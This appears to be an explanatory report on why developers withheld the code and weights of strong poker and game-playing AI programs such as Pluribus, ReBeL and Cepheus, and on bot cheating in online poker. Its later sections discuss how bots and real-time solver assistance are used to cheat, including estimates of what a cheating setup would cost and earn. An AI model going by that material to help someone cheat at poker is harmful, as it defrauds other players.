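# Withholding strong game-playing AI: the decisions, the reasons and the effects on release norms

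## The parts of a game-playing system and the ways to release them

In July 2019 Facebook and Carnegie Mellon University announced Pluribus, a program that beat elite professionals at six-player no-limit Texas hold'em, the most widely played form of poker. *Superhuman AI for multiplayer poker* (2019) explains how the program worked, but Brown and Sandholm withheld the code because they judged that the risk of releasing it outweighed the benefits, given that people play poker commercially.

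Researchers have tested artificial intelligence on games for decades because games have fixed rules, clear results and human champions to measure a program against. IBM's Deep Blue beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. AlphaGo, from Google's laboratory DeepMind, beat the Go professional Lee Sedol in 2016, and by 2019 programs were beating professionals at poker and at the video games StarCraft II and Dota 2. After each success, the developer had to decide who else should have the program. A *release norm* is an expectation that developers share about what to publish, when and to whom. This report also covers GPT-2, a text generator that OpenAI announced in 2019, because OpenAI faced the same decision and argued the matter in public.

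A program is *superhuman* if it reliably beats the best human players over enough games to rule out luck. Pluribus played 10,000 hands against professionals, five at a time, and won an average of 48 thousandths of a big blind per hand (the big blind is the larger of the two forced bets that open a hand). The standard error was 25 thousandths, and a program with no real edge would have about a 3% chance of doing this well. The result meets the usual standard for statistical significance, though not by a wide margin. AlphaStar, DeepMind's StarCraft II program, was not superhuman by this definition. It ranked above 99.8% of about 90,000 active players on the European server, so as many as 180 people may have ranked above it.

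### What such a system consists of

The *game interface* enforces the rules, shows the program what it may see and carries out its moves. It is a small piece of software for poker but a large one for StarCraft II, whose interface DeepMind and the game's maker, Blizzard, made public in 2017. The interface also sets the conditions of play. DeepMind's announcement, *AlphaStar* (2019), describes a cap of 22 actions every five seconds and a camera that showed the program only part of the map at a time, as a human player's screen does.

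The *training method* is the procedure by which the program improves. Most of these programs used *self-play*, in which a program improves by playing copies of itself. Pluribus did so with a technique called Monte Carlo counterfactual regret minimization. The program deals a hand and plays all six seats, at random to begin with. It then goes back over the decisions of one seat and works out what each alternative action would have earned. The difference between that figure and what the seat's current strategy earns on average goes into a running total, the regret *R(I, a)*, where *a* is the action and *I* is everything the player knew at that moment. The next time the situation comes up, the program picks each action with probability

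σ(*I, a*) = *R*⁺(*I, a*) / Σ *R*⁺(*I, b*),

where *R*⁺ is the regret if it is positive and zero otherwise, and the sum runs over all available actions *b*. If the totals for raising, calling and folding stood at 30, 10 and −20, the program would raise three times in four, call once in four and never fold. If no total is positive, it chooses evenly.

Turning a published method into *training code*, the software that runs it at full scale, takes a lot of further work. No-limit hold'em has far too many situations to treat one by one, so Pluribus groups similar ones together and considers only a few bet sizes at a time. *Supplementary Materials for Superhuman AI for multiplayer poker* (Brown and Sandholm, 2019) lists the engineering this took: small integers in place of larger numbers, memory set aside for a betting sequence only when it first occurs, and a rule that skips hopeless actions in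 95% of rounds. Some systems also need *data* from people. AlphaStar first learned to imitate people from 971,000 recorded human games. Pluribus and DeepMind's AlphaZero needed no human data. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017) reports that AlphaZero started from the rules alone and reached superhuman play at chess, shogi and Go within 24 hours.

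Training a neural network produces *weights*, the numbers the network has learned, and anyone who has them can run the model. AlphaStar had 139 million weights, of which it needed 55 million to play. Training Pluribus, which has no neural network, produces a *blueprint strategy*, a precomputed plan for the whole game that the program refines by *search* during play. Pluribus follows the blueprint closely only in the first of the four betting rounds. After that, it searches for a finer strategy for the current hand, allowing for the chance that any player may switch to folding, calling or raising more often than the blueprint would. Each search takes between 1 and 33 seconds.

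The last part is *computing power*, and the systems differ greatly in how much they used. Pluribus's blueprint took eight days on one 64-core server, at a cost that Brown and Sandholm put at about $144, and the finished program ran on two processors. According to the Chessprogramming wiki, AlphaZero generated its practice games on 5,000 of Google's specialized AI chips and trained its networks on 64 more. In *Combining Deep Reinforcement Learning and Search for Imperfect-Information Games*, Brown, Bakhtin and colleagues (2020) used up to 128 machines with eight graphics processors each for ReBeL, a later poker program from Facebook.

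Which part is worth withholding depends on these numbers. Anyone with working Pluribus code could have made a blueprint for the price of a dinner, so publishing the code but withholding the blueprint would have achieved almost nothing. Few people could have repeated AlphaZero's training even with the code, so its weights were the scarce part.

### What each kind of release hands over

A scientific *paper* describes the idea and the evidence for it. A specialist can learn what worked, try the same approach on another problem, and perhaps attempt a *replication*, which means building an equivalent system without the original code or weights. The paper leaves out the many small choices that make a program strong.

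*Pseudocode*, a human-readable description of an algorithm that somebody must still program before it runs, narrows that gap. The Pluribus supplement sets out the blueprint computation line by line, including the regret level (minus 300 million) below which the program starts skipping an action. According to Scientific American's *Humans Fold*, the pseudocode was meant to let other AI researchers generally reproduce the work. They would still have to build the system that sorts card situations into 200 groups per betting round after the first, using features specific to poker. They would also have to choose bet sizes, which Brown and Sandholm did by hand, based on what earlier versions of the program had tended to use. Newcomers have no earlier versions to consult.

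Anyone with the *code* can run the training, check the claims directly and modify the system. How strong a player they can get from it depends on the cost of the computing and on which game the code plays. Brown and colleagues released ReBeL's code for Liar's Dice, a bluffing game, but not for poker. Researchers can study the whole method in that code, but someone who wanted to cheat at poker would have to write the poker-specific part and pay for the training.

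*Weights* are the quickest route to a working system because the recipient can skip training, but they cannot be recalled once copies exist. Weights alone may also produce a weaker player if the program relies on search. Libratus, the two-player poker program that preceded Pluribus, is an example. It played against Baby Tartanian8, the strongest earlier poker program, both with and without its full search procedure. Using only its raw blueprint, Libratus lost by 8 thousandths of a big blind per hand, which is within the margin of error of a tie. With full search, it won by 63 thousandths. Someone who obtained the blueprint without the search code would have had a respectable player, but a weaker one than the system that beat the professionals.

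*Recorded games* let people study how a program plays without being able to run it. *Rational AI* (2021) uses the 10,000 Pluribus hands to compare how humans and the program respond to situations that tempt people into irrational play. It mistakenly calls the hands a "training dataset", but Pluribus trained only against itself. *Recording and Describing Poker Hands* (2023) uses the same hands to test a new file format. The hands are of limited use for copying Pluribus, though. The program mixes its actions at random, so each recorded decision shows one draw from a set of probabilities but not the probabilities themselves. The hands also cover few of the possible situations, since a player can face more than 2.4 billion strategically different combinations of cards on the final betting round alone.

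The developer can also keep the program and let others play against it. This is called *hosted play*, a form of *structured access*, in which people use a system through a controlled service without receiving its weights. Entrants in the Annual Computer Poker Competition could test their programs against Baby Tartanian8 this way. Access can also be narrower. AlphaStar played on Blizzard's public server under anonymous accounts, against people who had agreed to take part but could not choose it as an opponent. In hosted play, players learn how strong the system is and may find its weaknesses, but they cannot inspect its internals, and the developer can switch it off at any time.

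A developer can combine these forms of release and can also spread them over time. *Staged release* means publishing weaker versions first and stronger ones later, while watching for misuse. Each form affects *diffusion*, the spread of a capability to people other than its first developer. Diffusion also depends on whether outsiders replicate the system.

### What the developers published in seven cases

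| System | Game or task | Published | Not published |
|---|---|---|---|
| Libratus (2017) | Two-player poker | Paper, pseudocode | Code, blueprint |
| Pluribus (2019) | Six-player poker | Paper, pseudocode, 10,000 recorded hands | Code, blueprint |
| ReBeL (2020) | Two-player poker | Paper, pseudocode, code for Liar's Dice | Poker code and weights |
| AlphaGo and AlphaZero (2016–2018) | Go; later also chess and shogi | Papers, selected games, pseudocode for AlphaZero | Code, weights |
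| AlphaStar (2019) | StarCraft II | Paper, pseudocode, network details, replays of its online games; later, code for training on recorded games | Code for its self-play training, weights of the Grandmaster-level agents |
| OpenAI Five (2019) | Dota 2 | Paper, a few days of public online matches | Code, weights |
| GPT-2 (2019) | Writing text | Paper, code to run the model, smallest model in February, larger ones in stages until November | Training data, training code |

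A count of open releases based on press coverage will be too high. New Atlas' *Landmark AI system beats poker pros in multi-player Texas hold 'em* (2019) implies that the researchers had been more open with Libratus's code in 2017 than they were with Pluribus's two years later, but they withheld both. When the Libratus results appeared in *Science* in December 2017, the researchers gave the same reason for withholding the code as they later gave for Pluribus, in nearly the same words. They supplied pseudocode and disclosed an exclusive license to Strategic Machine, a company in which both researchers had a stake. The New Atlas reporter most likely mistook the pseudocode for code. The article also gets other details wrong, reporting 10,000 hands a day for twelve days when 10,000 was the total. *Inside the (deep) mind of AlphaZero*, by the chess writer Albert Silver (2018), also says that DeepMind's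 paper came with "sample code", when DeepMind supplied pseudocode.

### Withholding, and the reasons behind it

The last column of the table mixes two things that look the same from outside. *Withholding* is a decision to keep back a working system or part of it. Non-publication is only the absence of a release, and may mean that nobody found the time to clean up the code. Pluribus is clearly a case of withholding, because the researchers announced the decision. AlphaStar is harder to classify. Its developers' published statement about their code pointed readers to the game environment, the human replays and the pseudocode, but did not mention the agent's own code. They had evidently considered what to offer, but they did not explain why they offered no more.

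A *stated reason* is one the developer gave, and an *inferred reason* is one outsiders conclude from licenses, patents, costs or behavior. Stated reasons deserve consideration, but they can be incomplete. Brown told Business Insider that the team had held back the Pluribus code "in part" because of the effect on the poker community. Stated reasons can also be sincere but weak, since a developer may fear misuse that is already easy. If the stated reason is harm, its strength depends on *marginal risk*, the harm a release adds beyond what people can already do with existing tools.

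Inferred reasons rest on four main kinds of evidence, and all of them are easy to overread.

A license may have kept the Pluribus team from publishing most of the program, whatever the team thought about cheating. Facebook AI (2019) gave no reason in its announcement for withholding the code, but it disclosed that two companies founded by Sandholm had exclusively licensed the technology from his Carnegie Mellon laboratory. Brown and Sandholm acknowledged that the laboratory's earlier code made up the bulk of Pluribus. The terms of the license are not public, and the license does not show that the team would have published the code without it.

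Four of AlphaStar's developers filed a provisional patent application on the contents of their paper, which suggests that they or their employer saw commercial value in the method. The filing is weak evidence of a commercial motive for secrecy, because a patent protects a method that its owner discloses and so removes one reason to keep it secret. A provisional application also lapses after a year unless the applicant follows it up.

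High training costs can be used to argue for withholding a system or for releasing part of it. A company that has spent heavily on training has weights worth protecting, but the same expense means that few outsiders could use the training code, so releasing the code is less risky. Cost is more useful for ruling reasons out. The computing used to train Pluribus cost $144, so it was not withheld to protect that investment, though protecting the years of research behind its code may have been a reason.

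The best of the four is conduct in similar cases. ReBeL comes close to a controlled comparison, since the same people released the same method for Liar's Dice and withheld it for poker, the game with the online cheating problem. But Brown and colleagues also preferred Liar's Dice because the code is easier to follow and the game's size is easier to adjust. DeepMind withheld AlphaZero's chess weights although anyone could already download Stockfish, a chess engine far stronger than any human, so fear of cheating at chess can hardly have been the main motive. Several other explanations remain possible, including commercial value, code tied to Google's own hardware, and habit.

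## Pluribus and ReBeL: poker programs whose code was kept back

Tuomas Sandholm, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, had led research on computer poker for sixteen years when Pluribus appeared. He built it with Noam Brown, who was finishing a doctorate in the same department and had already taken a research job at Facebook. Poker attracted them because players hide their cards. A bluff loses its value once opponents expect it, whereas a good chess move stays good however often a player makes it, so a poker program has to work out how often to take each action.

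### From Libratus to Pluribus

Sandholm and Brown's previous program, Libratus, beat four professionals at two-player no-limit hold'em in January 2017. Spice (2017), in *Carnegie Mellon Reveals Inner Workings of Victorious AI*, describes its three parts. The first computed a blueprint strategy, detailed for the early betting rounds and coarse for the later ones. The second computed a finer strategy for the end of each hand as it was played, and solved the position again whenever an opponent bet an amount the blueprint did not cover. The third used the professionals' bet sizes to find gaps in the blueprint and filled them as the match went on. Over 120,000 hands, Libratus won 147 thousandths of a big blind per hand, about three times the margin Pluribus later achieved at a six-player table. Sandholm and Brown (2017), in *Science AMA Series*, a public question session on Reddit, put the chance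 of doing that well by luck alone at 1 in 5,000.

Libratus needed a supercomputer, while Pluribus could run on far more modest hardware. Carnegie Mellon University's *Carnegie Mellon and Facebook AI Beats Professionals in Six-Player Poker* (2019) reports that computing Libratus's strategies took around 15 million core hours (a core hour is one processor core working for an hour) and live play took 1,400 cores. Pluribus needed 12,400 core hours to compute its strategies and 28 cores for live play. Hardly anyone outside a large institution could have run Libratus at full strength when Sandholm and Brown held back its code in 2017, but a hobbyist could have trained and run Pluribus, whose code was withheld in 2019.

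### How Pluribus learned its blueprint

If Pluribus's regret totals in some situation are 30 for raising, 10 for calling and −20 for folding, it raises three times in four and calls once in four. Suppose that in the next round of training it reaches the same situation in a new hand and finds that raising would have earned 2 chips, calling 10 and folding 0. Its current mix earns 0.75 × 2 + 0.25 × 10 = 4 chips on average. Raising did 2 chips worse than that, calling 6 better and folding 4 worse, so the totals become 28, 16 and −24. The program now raises 28 times in 44, or about 64% of the time, and calls the other 36%. It will not fold here until the folding total rises above zero.

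Copies of the program hold the other five seats, so it can calculate what each untried action would have earned. To determine how an opponent would have answered a call, it looks up its own strategy for that seat. The copies also correct one another's strategies. If one version bluffs too rarely, the others learn to fold to its big bets. Bluffing then becomes profitable in hindsight, and its regret total rises until the program bluffs more.

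In a two-player game where one side wins exactly what the other loses, the average of all the strategies this procedure passes through converges on a *Nash equilibrium*, a pair of strategies that neither player can improve on alone. Someone who plays an equilibrium strategy cannot lose on average, whatever the opponent does. This guarantee does not hold with six players. Facebook AI illustrates why with a game in which several people each pick a point on a ring and try to be as far from the others as possible. Any even spacing is an equilibrium, but there are infinitely many even spacings, and players who each choose a different one will end up badly placed. Brown and Sandholm gave up on finding an equilibrium and aimed instead to beat the best human players. The evidence for Pluribus's strength is therefore entirely empirical, which makes it a greater loss that nobody outside the team could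 run the program again.

### How Pluribus searched during a hand

Storing a separate regret total for every decision point in no-limit hold'em would take more bytes than there are atoms in the universe, so the blueprint is coarse. Pluribus makes up for that by searching during play.

Chess programs look a few moves ahead and put a fixed value on each position they reach, which does not work when players hide information. Meta AI's *ReBeL* (2020) illustrates the problem with a version of rock-paper-scissors in which the winner gains, and the loser loses, two points instead of one whenever either player chooses scissors. The equilibrium is to play rock 40% of the time, paper 40% and scissors 20%. If a program assumes that its opponent will always stick to that mix, all three choices look equally good, each earning zero on average, so the program might play rock every time. A real opponent would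 switch to paper, and the program would lose a point a game.

Pluribus lets every player change strategy at the point where its look-ahead stops. Each can finish the hand by following the blueprint or one of three altered blueprints, which lean toward folding, calling or raising. A plan that works against only one of these will do badly against another, so the search settles on a more balanced one. (Carnegie Mellon's announcement gives the number of strategies as five, but Facebook AI and Scientific American list four.) Because the search stops after a few moves, it needs little computing power. Pluribus used two processors, while Libratus needed 100 for a game with one opponent, even though it searched only in the last two betting rounds.

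Pluribus also has to avoid revealing its cards through its play. At each decision, it tracks how likely it would have been to reach that point with each hand it might hold. It computes a strategy for all of those hands together, including a suitable number of bluffs among the strong bets, and then plays the part for its actual hand. It does not adjust to particular opponents, so it may win less than it could from weak players, but strong ones have no adjustments to exploit.

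### The matches against professionals

The 10,000 hands against five professionals took twelve days. The researchers chose the five each day from a pool of thirteen, all of whom had won more than $1 million at poker. Everyone began each hand with 10,000 chips, and the forced bets were 50 and 100. According to *Let's Read*, a blog post that quotes the *Science* paper at length, each professional kept one alias throughout, so the others could study that player's habits without knowing who it was. The professionals split $50,000 based on their results, earning between $0.40 and $1.60 a hand. According to Quartz, Facebook paid $56,000 in prize money across both tests, nearly 400 times what the blueprint cost to compute.

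Ten thousand hands is a small sample for poker, and a top professional can lose money over that many through bad cards alone. The researchers therefore scored the hands with AIVAT, a method that estimates what each situation was worth and uses that estimate to remove luck from the score. If Pluribus receives a very strong hand, AIVAT deducts roughly what such a hand would be expected to win. The correction favors neither side on average, and Facebook AI says it needed about a tenth as many hands for the same certainty. Brown and colleagues published the score of ReBeL's later match against the professional Dong Kim both with and without the correction. Before the correction, Kim lost 358 thousandths of a big blind per hand, with a standard error of 188. After it, he lost 165 with a standard error of 69, so the program's measured win was smaller but more certain.

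Pluribus's corrected margin of 48 thousandths of a big blind per hand is about 5 big blinds per 100 hands. Facebook AI puts the chance that a program with no edge would do so well at 0.021, while *Let's Read* quotes the paper as giving 0.028. The paper's own numbers fit 0.028 better, since 48 is 1.92 standard errors above zero and luck exceeds that about 2.7% of the time. Facebook's post doesn't explain its lower figure. Both figures count only luck in Pluribus's favor. A two-sided test, which also allows for Pluribus being worse than the professionals, would give about 5.5%, just above the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance.

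In the other format, one professional played 5,000 hands against five copies of Pluribus. The copies could not gang up, because the program neither adapts to its opponents nor knows who they are. Chris Ferguson and Darren Elias lost an average of 3.2 big blinds per 100 hands, with a standard error of 1.5. After submitting the final paper, the team added Linus Loeliger, whom many regard as the best six-player no-limit cash player in the world. Individually, Elias lost 4.0 big blinds per 100 hands (standard error 2.2), Ferguson 2.5 (2.0) and Loeliger 0.5 (1.0). Loeliger's loss is half a standard error, so 5,000 hands are too few to show that he does worse than break even against the program. The matches are therefore good evidence that Pluribus beats a table of strong professionals, but only weak evidence that it beats the very best player.

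Pluribus's winning margin matters to the question of release because it determines how much a cheat could earn. Facebook AI calculated that with chips worth a dollar each, Pluribus would have made about $1,000 an hour, but that assumes a $100 big blind, and few people play for such stakes. At a table with a $1 big blind, the same margin is worth about five cents a hand. *Let's Read* priced a computer capable of running Pluribus at under $2,000, so a cheat would need about 42,000 hands to pay for it, before the poker site's fees. That figure assumes opponents as good as the professionals in the test, and ordinary players would probably lose faster. A cheat could also run the program on several accounts.

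### The arguments over keeping the code

Brown and Sandholm explained in one sentence in *Science* that the risk of releasing the code outweighs the benefits. As *Let's Read* points out, they did not name the risk. Press coverage was more specific. Brown told MIT Technology Review that the program could be "very dangerous for the poker community", a remark New Atlas repeated. Scientific American explained that publishing the code would probably spread superhuman programs and disrupt online poker.

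There is a good argument for withholding the code. Anyone who had it would have needed little more to build a working cheat. Training was cheap, and Brown told Business Insider that similar software could probably run on an iPhone and play only slightly worse. Researchers may not have lost much. When a Reddit user asked in 2017 about adapting Libratus for another purpose, Sandholm and Brown replied that the published pseudocode covered the core idea. It left out poker-specific optimizations that made the program orders of magnitude faster at poker but were probably irrelevant elsewhere. If that also held for Pluribus, the withheld code would have helped people win at poker but would have been almost useless for studying auctions or negotiation, a separation that developers worried about misuse can rarely make.

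But the same answer shows that withholding the code was a weak barrier. The optimizations, they wrote, "take a while to understand and implement correctly". A determined cheat could do that skilled work or hire someone to do it. One commenter on *Let's Read* asked how much work it would be to rebuild Pluribus from the pseudocode, but got no answer, although the case for withholding depends on it. Keeping the code private delayed cheats very little if the work takes an expert a few weeks, but kept out nearly everyone if it takes a year of trial and error.

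Sandholm and Brown had also been fairly relaxed about bots in 2017. They noted that poker sites were already hunting for bots and needed to catch only enough to make running one unprofitable, since a site confiscates the whole bankroll of a bot it catches. The fall in running costs may explain Brown's 2019 warning, which is otherwise hard to reconcile with this view. A cheat running Libratus would have lost money on the hardware alone, so even weak policing would have been enough of a deterrent, whereas Pluribus cost almost nothing to run.

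Withholding the code also made the results harder to check. Outsiders could recalculate the score from the 10,000 published hands but could not continue the match, and Loeliger's result means a longer match is needed. Letting outsiders play against a hosted copy of Pluribus, as the team had already allowed with Baby Tartanian8, might have met this need. The team ruled out more matches between Libratus and other programs because the computing would be expensive, but that objection hardly applies to Pluribus, which ran on two processors. A cheat could have copied hands from a real game into a hosted Pluribus and used its answers, but admitting only known researchers or slowing the replies would have removed most of that risk.

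Some of Pluribus's strategy reached players anyway, through the paper and the press. During training it tried *limping* (calling the big blind instead of raising or folding) and gradually dropped it, except in the small-blind seat, where limping costs only half as much. Most professionals already thought limping was a mistake. They also disapproved of the *donk bet*, in which a player who only called in one betting round opens the next round with a bet, but Pluribus made donk bets far more often than they did. Anyone can copy these habits without a computer and within the rules.

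### The licenses

The commercial explanation for withholding starts with Libratus, whose technology Strategic Machine had licensed exclusively by December 2017. In *Super-Human AI for Strategic Reasoning*, Sandholm listed both the company and his university as affiliations. By November 2018, Strategic Machine and Strategy Robot held exclusive licenses to Libratus and other technologies from the laboratory, according to *CSD's Sandholm, Brown To Receive Minsky Medal* (Spice, 2018). Strategic Machine covered poker, gaming, business and medicine, while Strategy Robot covered defense and intelligence. In August 2018, Strategy Robot won a two-year US Army contract worth up to $10 million, according to an article carried by CNAS (2019), a Washington think tank.

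An exclusive license normally stops the owner from granting the same rights to anyone else, so releasing Pluribus's code as open source would presumably have required the companies' consent. Brown and Sandholm had stakes in both companies and could probably have obtained it, but they had a financial reason not to ask.

Libratus is the best evidence for the commercial explanation. In 2017, when almost nobody could have afforded to run it at full strength, Brown and Sandholm gave the same reason for withholding it as they did for Pluribus in 2019. The danger was far greater by then, but the license was in place both times and the decision was the same.

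The parties' statements about future uses of Pluribus also suggest that protecting poker players was not their only concern. Carnegie Mellon University stated that the poker-specific code written jointly with Facebook "will not be applied to defense applications" and that the parties could otherwise use it as they wished. A Facebook spokesperson, Ari Entin, told Quartz that defense had been prominent in the Libratus project and that the company wanted to make its position clear. But Sandholm told the same reporter that the joint code could not be used for anything except poker, which would already rule out defense. The parties kept the code from outsiders but left themselves free to use it in poker, where they thought it dangerous. This does not show that they planned to do so, and Scientific American reported that Facebook had no immediate plans to exploit the program.

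On the other side, a company trying to protect trade secrets would not normally publish pseudocode for its main algorithms, with settings included, in a leading journal. The optimizations that Brown and Sandholm kept back mattered mainly for poker, only one of Strategic Machine's fields, and would have been of little use to a firm selling war games or pricing software. The terms for the joint code are ambiguous evidence. The parties were free to use it as they wished outside defense, so the laboratory's license may not have stopped them from publishing that part, but they still did not. This is equally consistent with a fear of cheating and with the fact that the joint code would not run without the licensed code underneath.

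ReBeL is better evidence of why Pluribus was kept private. Its paper came from four researchers at Facebook, including Brown but not Sandholm. Unlike Libratus and Pluribus, ReBeL did not depend on grouping similar hands, so it had less need of the laboratory's code. Brown and his colleagues still withheld the poker version and gave cheating as a reason. The concern therefore seems to have been real, and strong enough to block a release where the licenses probably had little force. Two facts complicate this evidence: Brown had a stake in Sandholm's companies, and the ReBeL paper says cheating was "partly" the reason, much as Brown had said "in part" of Pluribus. Still, the most likely reading is that either motive alone would have kept Pluribus private. If so, the case is a poor example of a developer giving something up for safety, because Sandholm and Brown had nothing commercial to lose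 by withholding the code.

### ReBeL and the release on a substitute game

Brown told Scientific American in 2019 that the team would "close the books on poker". The next year he and three Facebook colleagues introduced ReBeL, a program meant to play any two-player game in which one side's gain is the other's loss, and used poker to show that it worked.

ReBeL treats poker as a strategically identical game in which nothing the players know is secret. Meta AI (Facebook until 2021) explains the idea with a simple card game. Two players each receive one card from a deck of 52 and can fold, call or raise. In the second version, only a referee sees the cards. Each player announces how likely they would be to take each action with each possible card, and the referee looks at the real card and acts on the player's behalf. Everyone can then work out the probability that each player holds each card,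 and can update it after every action. The researchers call a position in this version a *public belief state*, which consists of the public cards and bets along with those probabilities. In two-player hold'em each player may hold any of 1,326 pairs of cards, so a position includes 2,652 probabilities.

With the secrecy gone, a method close to AlphaZero's applies. ReBeL searches from the current position to the end of the betting round and uses a neural network to estimate the value of the positions there. The result becomes a training example for the network. The program then moves to one of those later positions and repeats the process until the hand ends. Brown and colleagues prove that this procedure approaches a Nash equilibrium if the network is accurate enough. In tests, ReBeL beat two past champions of the Annual Computer Poker Competition, Slumbot by 45 thousandths of a big blind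 per hand and Baby Tartanian8 by 9 thousandths. It also beat Kim over 7,500 hands, and it never took more than five seconds for a decision.

Superhuman poker programs already existed, so Brown and colleagues had to explain what ReBeL added to the danger, and they pointed to its flexibility. Earlier programs generally assumed a certain number of chips and certain bet sizes, and retraining them for other amounts takes too long to do during a game. ReBeL trained with stacks of 50 to 250 big blinds and with bet sizes that varied slightly at random, and it can work out a strategy for new amounts in seconds. This matters because everyone in the Pluribus tests started every hand with exactly 100 big blinds, while players at a real online table carry their stacks from one hand to the next. A cheat could have trained several Pluribus blueprints in advance at $144 each, but six players with different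 stacks produce too many combinations to cover well. Pluribus was therefore less ready for use at a real table than the warnings suggested. ReBeL was readier in that respect, but it could play against only one opponent.

The team instead released code for Liar's Dice, a game in which players roll dice in secret and bid on what everyone has rolled. They chose it partly because people play it less competitively. It is in one way a better scientific test than poker, because the versions they used are small enough to measure exactly how far a strategy falls short of an equilibrium. The released code works well for researchers who want to apply ReBeL to a new game.

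The team did not release the poker code, the trained networks, or the means of checking the headline result. The poker system was much larger than the one for Liar's Dice. For poker, the team generated practice hands on 720 graphics processors across 90 machines and used a network with six hidden layers of 1,536 units. For Liar's Dice, they used one graphics processor, 60 threads on ordinary processors, and a network with two layers of 256 units. In the versions of Liar's Dice they tested, a player can have at most nine different rolls, compared with 1,326 possible hands in hold'em.

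The Liar's Dice experiments also leave out some of what made the poker program strong. For poker, ReBeL used a second network that gave each search a good starting strategy, but the team trained no such network for Liar's Dice. For poker, the team also changed how the search values the positions at its edge, which turned a loss to Baby Tartanian8 of 10 thousandths of a big blind per hand into a win of 9. The Liar's Dice results do not use this change. The paper describes all of this, along with the network sizes and training settings, so the information was available to anyone who could build on it.

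The decision on ReBeL looks different from the one on Pluribus because of computing cost. Anyone with ReBeL's poker code but not its trained networks would still have needed a training run on hundreds of graphics processors, which few poker cheats could pay for in 2020. Most of the protection therefore came from keeping back the networks. Publishing the poker training code without them would have added a modest risk, which would have grown as computing became cheaper. Brown and colleagues did not discuss this middle option. They may have thought that a smaller training run would produce a program good enough to beat amateurs, the players a cheat would look for.

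Meta AI announced the Liar's Dice code in December 2020 as a way to help other researchers build on the work, without mentioning cheating or the withheld poker code. Readers had to consult the paper's broader impact statement to learn that the dice game was a substitute for poker.

### Cepheus, a poker program that anyone could consult

A laboratory at the University of Alberta in Canada had faced a similar choice in 2015 and released the code for its program, Cepheus. Cepheus plays two-player *limit* hold'em, in which the rules fix the size of every bet. *Heads-Up Limit Hold'em Poker Is Solved* (Bowling, Burch and colleagues, 2017) describes the game as "essentially weakly solved", meaning that Cepheus's strategy is so close to unbeatable that a lifetime of play would not be enough to show that it falls short. No one has made a claim that strong for Pluribus or ReBeL at no-limit poker.

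The University of Alberta (2015) put Cepheus's strategy online and invited the public to play against it or query what it would do in a given situation. The queries were riskier, because a cheat in a real game could use them to look up the right play for free, with no hardware or programming skill. The researchers also released the training program, CFR+, on a university page under a BSD license, which lets anyone reuse the code, even in commercial products. Few people could have repeated the training, but nobody needed to while the answers were on a public website. The training used 4,800 processors for 68 days (Tammelin, Burch and colleagues, 2015, *Solving Heads-up Limit Texas Hold'em*). That is about 7.8 million processor hours, more than 600 times what Pluribus needed.

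Publishing Cepheus probably did less harm than publishing Pluribus would have. Two-player limit hold'em is the smallest variant of poker that people play, and six-player no-limit is the most popular, so someone using Cepheus to cheat had fewer potential victims. That is a reasonable ground for treating the two programs differently. There was also a legal difference, since the Alberta researchers could offer their code to everyone, while Sandholm's laboratory had granted exclusive rights to its own. We can't tell from the comparison which difference mattered more, but it does show that poker researchers had no common rule against publishing a program that nobody could beat, and that a university could run one as a public service.

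## Cheating in online poker before and after Pluribus

The case for keeping Pluribus private rested on the risk of cheating in online poker, where players can't see whether a person or a program is choosing an opponent's bets. In Bloomberg's 2024 podcast *The Geniuses Who Invented the World's Best Poker Bots*, the reporter Kit Chellel estimates that poker sites earn about $3 billion a year and that players bet $100 billion or more. A group in Siberia had been making money with a good poker program since about 2012, so releasing Pluribus would have done less damage than if cheats had no such programs.

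### How a strong strategy becomes cheating

Poker sites treat both bots and real-time assistance as cheating. A *bot* is a program that plays on its own, and it can do so all night without getting tired or angry. In *real-time assistance*, a person plays but asks a program what to do during the hand. The program is often a *solver*, which computes a near-equilibrium strategy for one situation after the user enters the cards, the chips and the possible bet sizes.

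Players also use solvers between sessions to find their mistakes, and two such programs, PioSOLVER and PokerSnowie, were on sale before Pluribus existed. Consulting a solver is cheating only during a hand. A site therefore can't solve the problem by keeping solvers off the market.

Commercial solvers already gave cheats much of what Pluribus would have given them. PioSOLVER solves hands with two players left, while Pluribus could handle six from the first bet. But most hands at a six-player table are down to two players after the first betting round, and players can memorize charts for the opening decisions, which narrows the gap. Pluribus's larger advantage was convenience. Somebody has to set up each problem for a solver, whereas Pluribus followed the hand by itself and answered in seconds, so it would have been much easier to automate. A cheat would still have needed software to connect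 it to a poker site.

### Bots before 2019

People were selling poker bots by the mid-2000s. *The Rise of the PokerBots*, a post on the programmer's blog Coding Horror, quotes a Wired article about WinHoldEm, a commercial bot that was making years of rumors among online players come true. These early bots were not very strong, and GS1, one of Sandholm's first programs, beat the best ones then on sale. But a bot can take money from casual players without being strong by a researcher's standards.

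Sandholm's later program Tartanian7, for two-player no-limit hold'em, won the Annual Computer Poker Competition in 2014. Card Player's *Championship Poker Bot*, an interview with him, called it "a nuclear weapon for poker" in its headline and said he aimed to build the world's best player of that game and possibly the ultimate training tool for it. He had tested GS1 against commercial bots years earlier, so he can't have thought in 2019 that Pluribus would introduce bots to online poker. The more defensible worry is that releasing it would have improved the bots and given more people access to good ones.

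By 2012 one person with cheap equipment could build a very good poker program, at least for the simplest form of the game. IEEE Spectrum's *Champions Declared in AI Poker Tournament*, written by a member of the University of Alberta's team, describes how the hobbyist Eric Jackson won both of that year's events in two-player limit hold'em with a program called Slumbot. The Alberta team used supercomputers, while Jackson used low-end machines, stored the data on disk because he was short of memory, and let the computation run for four months. His success shows that a lack of institutional computing had stopped being much of an obstacle well before 2019, but not that a hobbyist could have built Pluribus, because Slumbot did not play six-player no-limit, the game that Pluribus later mastered.

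### Bot Farm Corporation

Chellel, Rudnitsky and Swarovskaya investigated a group that poker players call Bot Farm Corporation, or BF Corp, in *The Russian Bot Army That Conquered Online Poker* (2024). It began with students in Omsk, in Siberia, who took up online poker during the boom of the 2000s. They borrowed money from their parents and paid for friends to play in return for a share of the winnings. An extract on Longreads describes them practicing with dried pasta for chips, in games where only the winner got a meal. Within a year or two, about 50 students came to the dormitory each evening to play through the night.

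Then the group replaced its players with software. Card Player's *New Report Details Major Siberian Poker Bot Operation* explains that the program, Neo, chose its moves using a three-terabyte database of past games and could exploit a particular opponent's habits. The group planned for a time to sell it as training software, and promoted it with the name of Chris Moneymaker, the amateur whose 2003 World Series of Poker win had set off the boom. Moneymaker says he never agreed to this.

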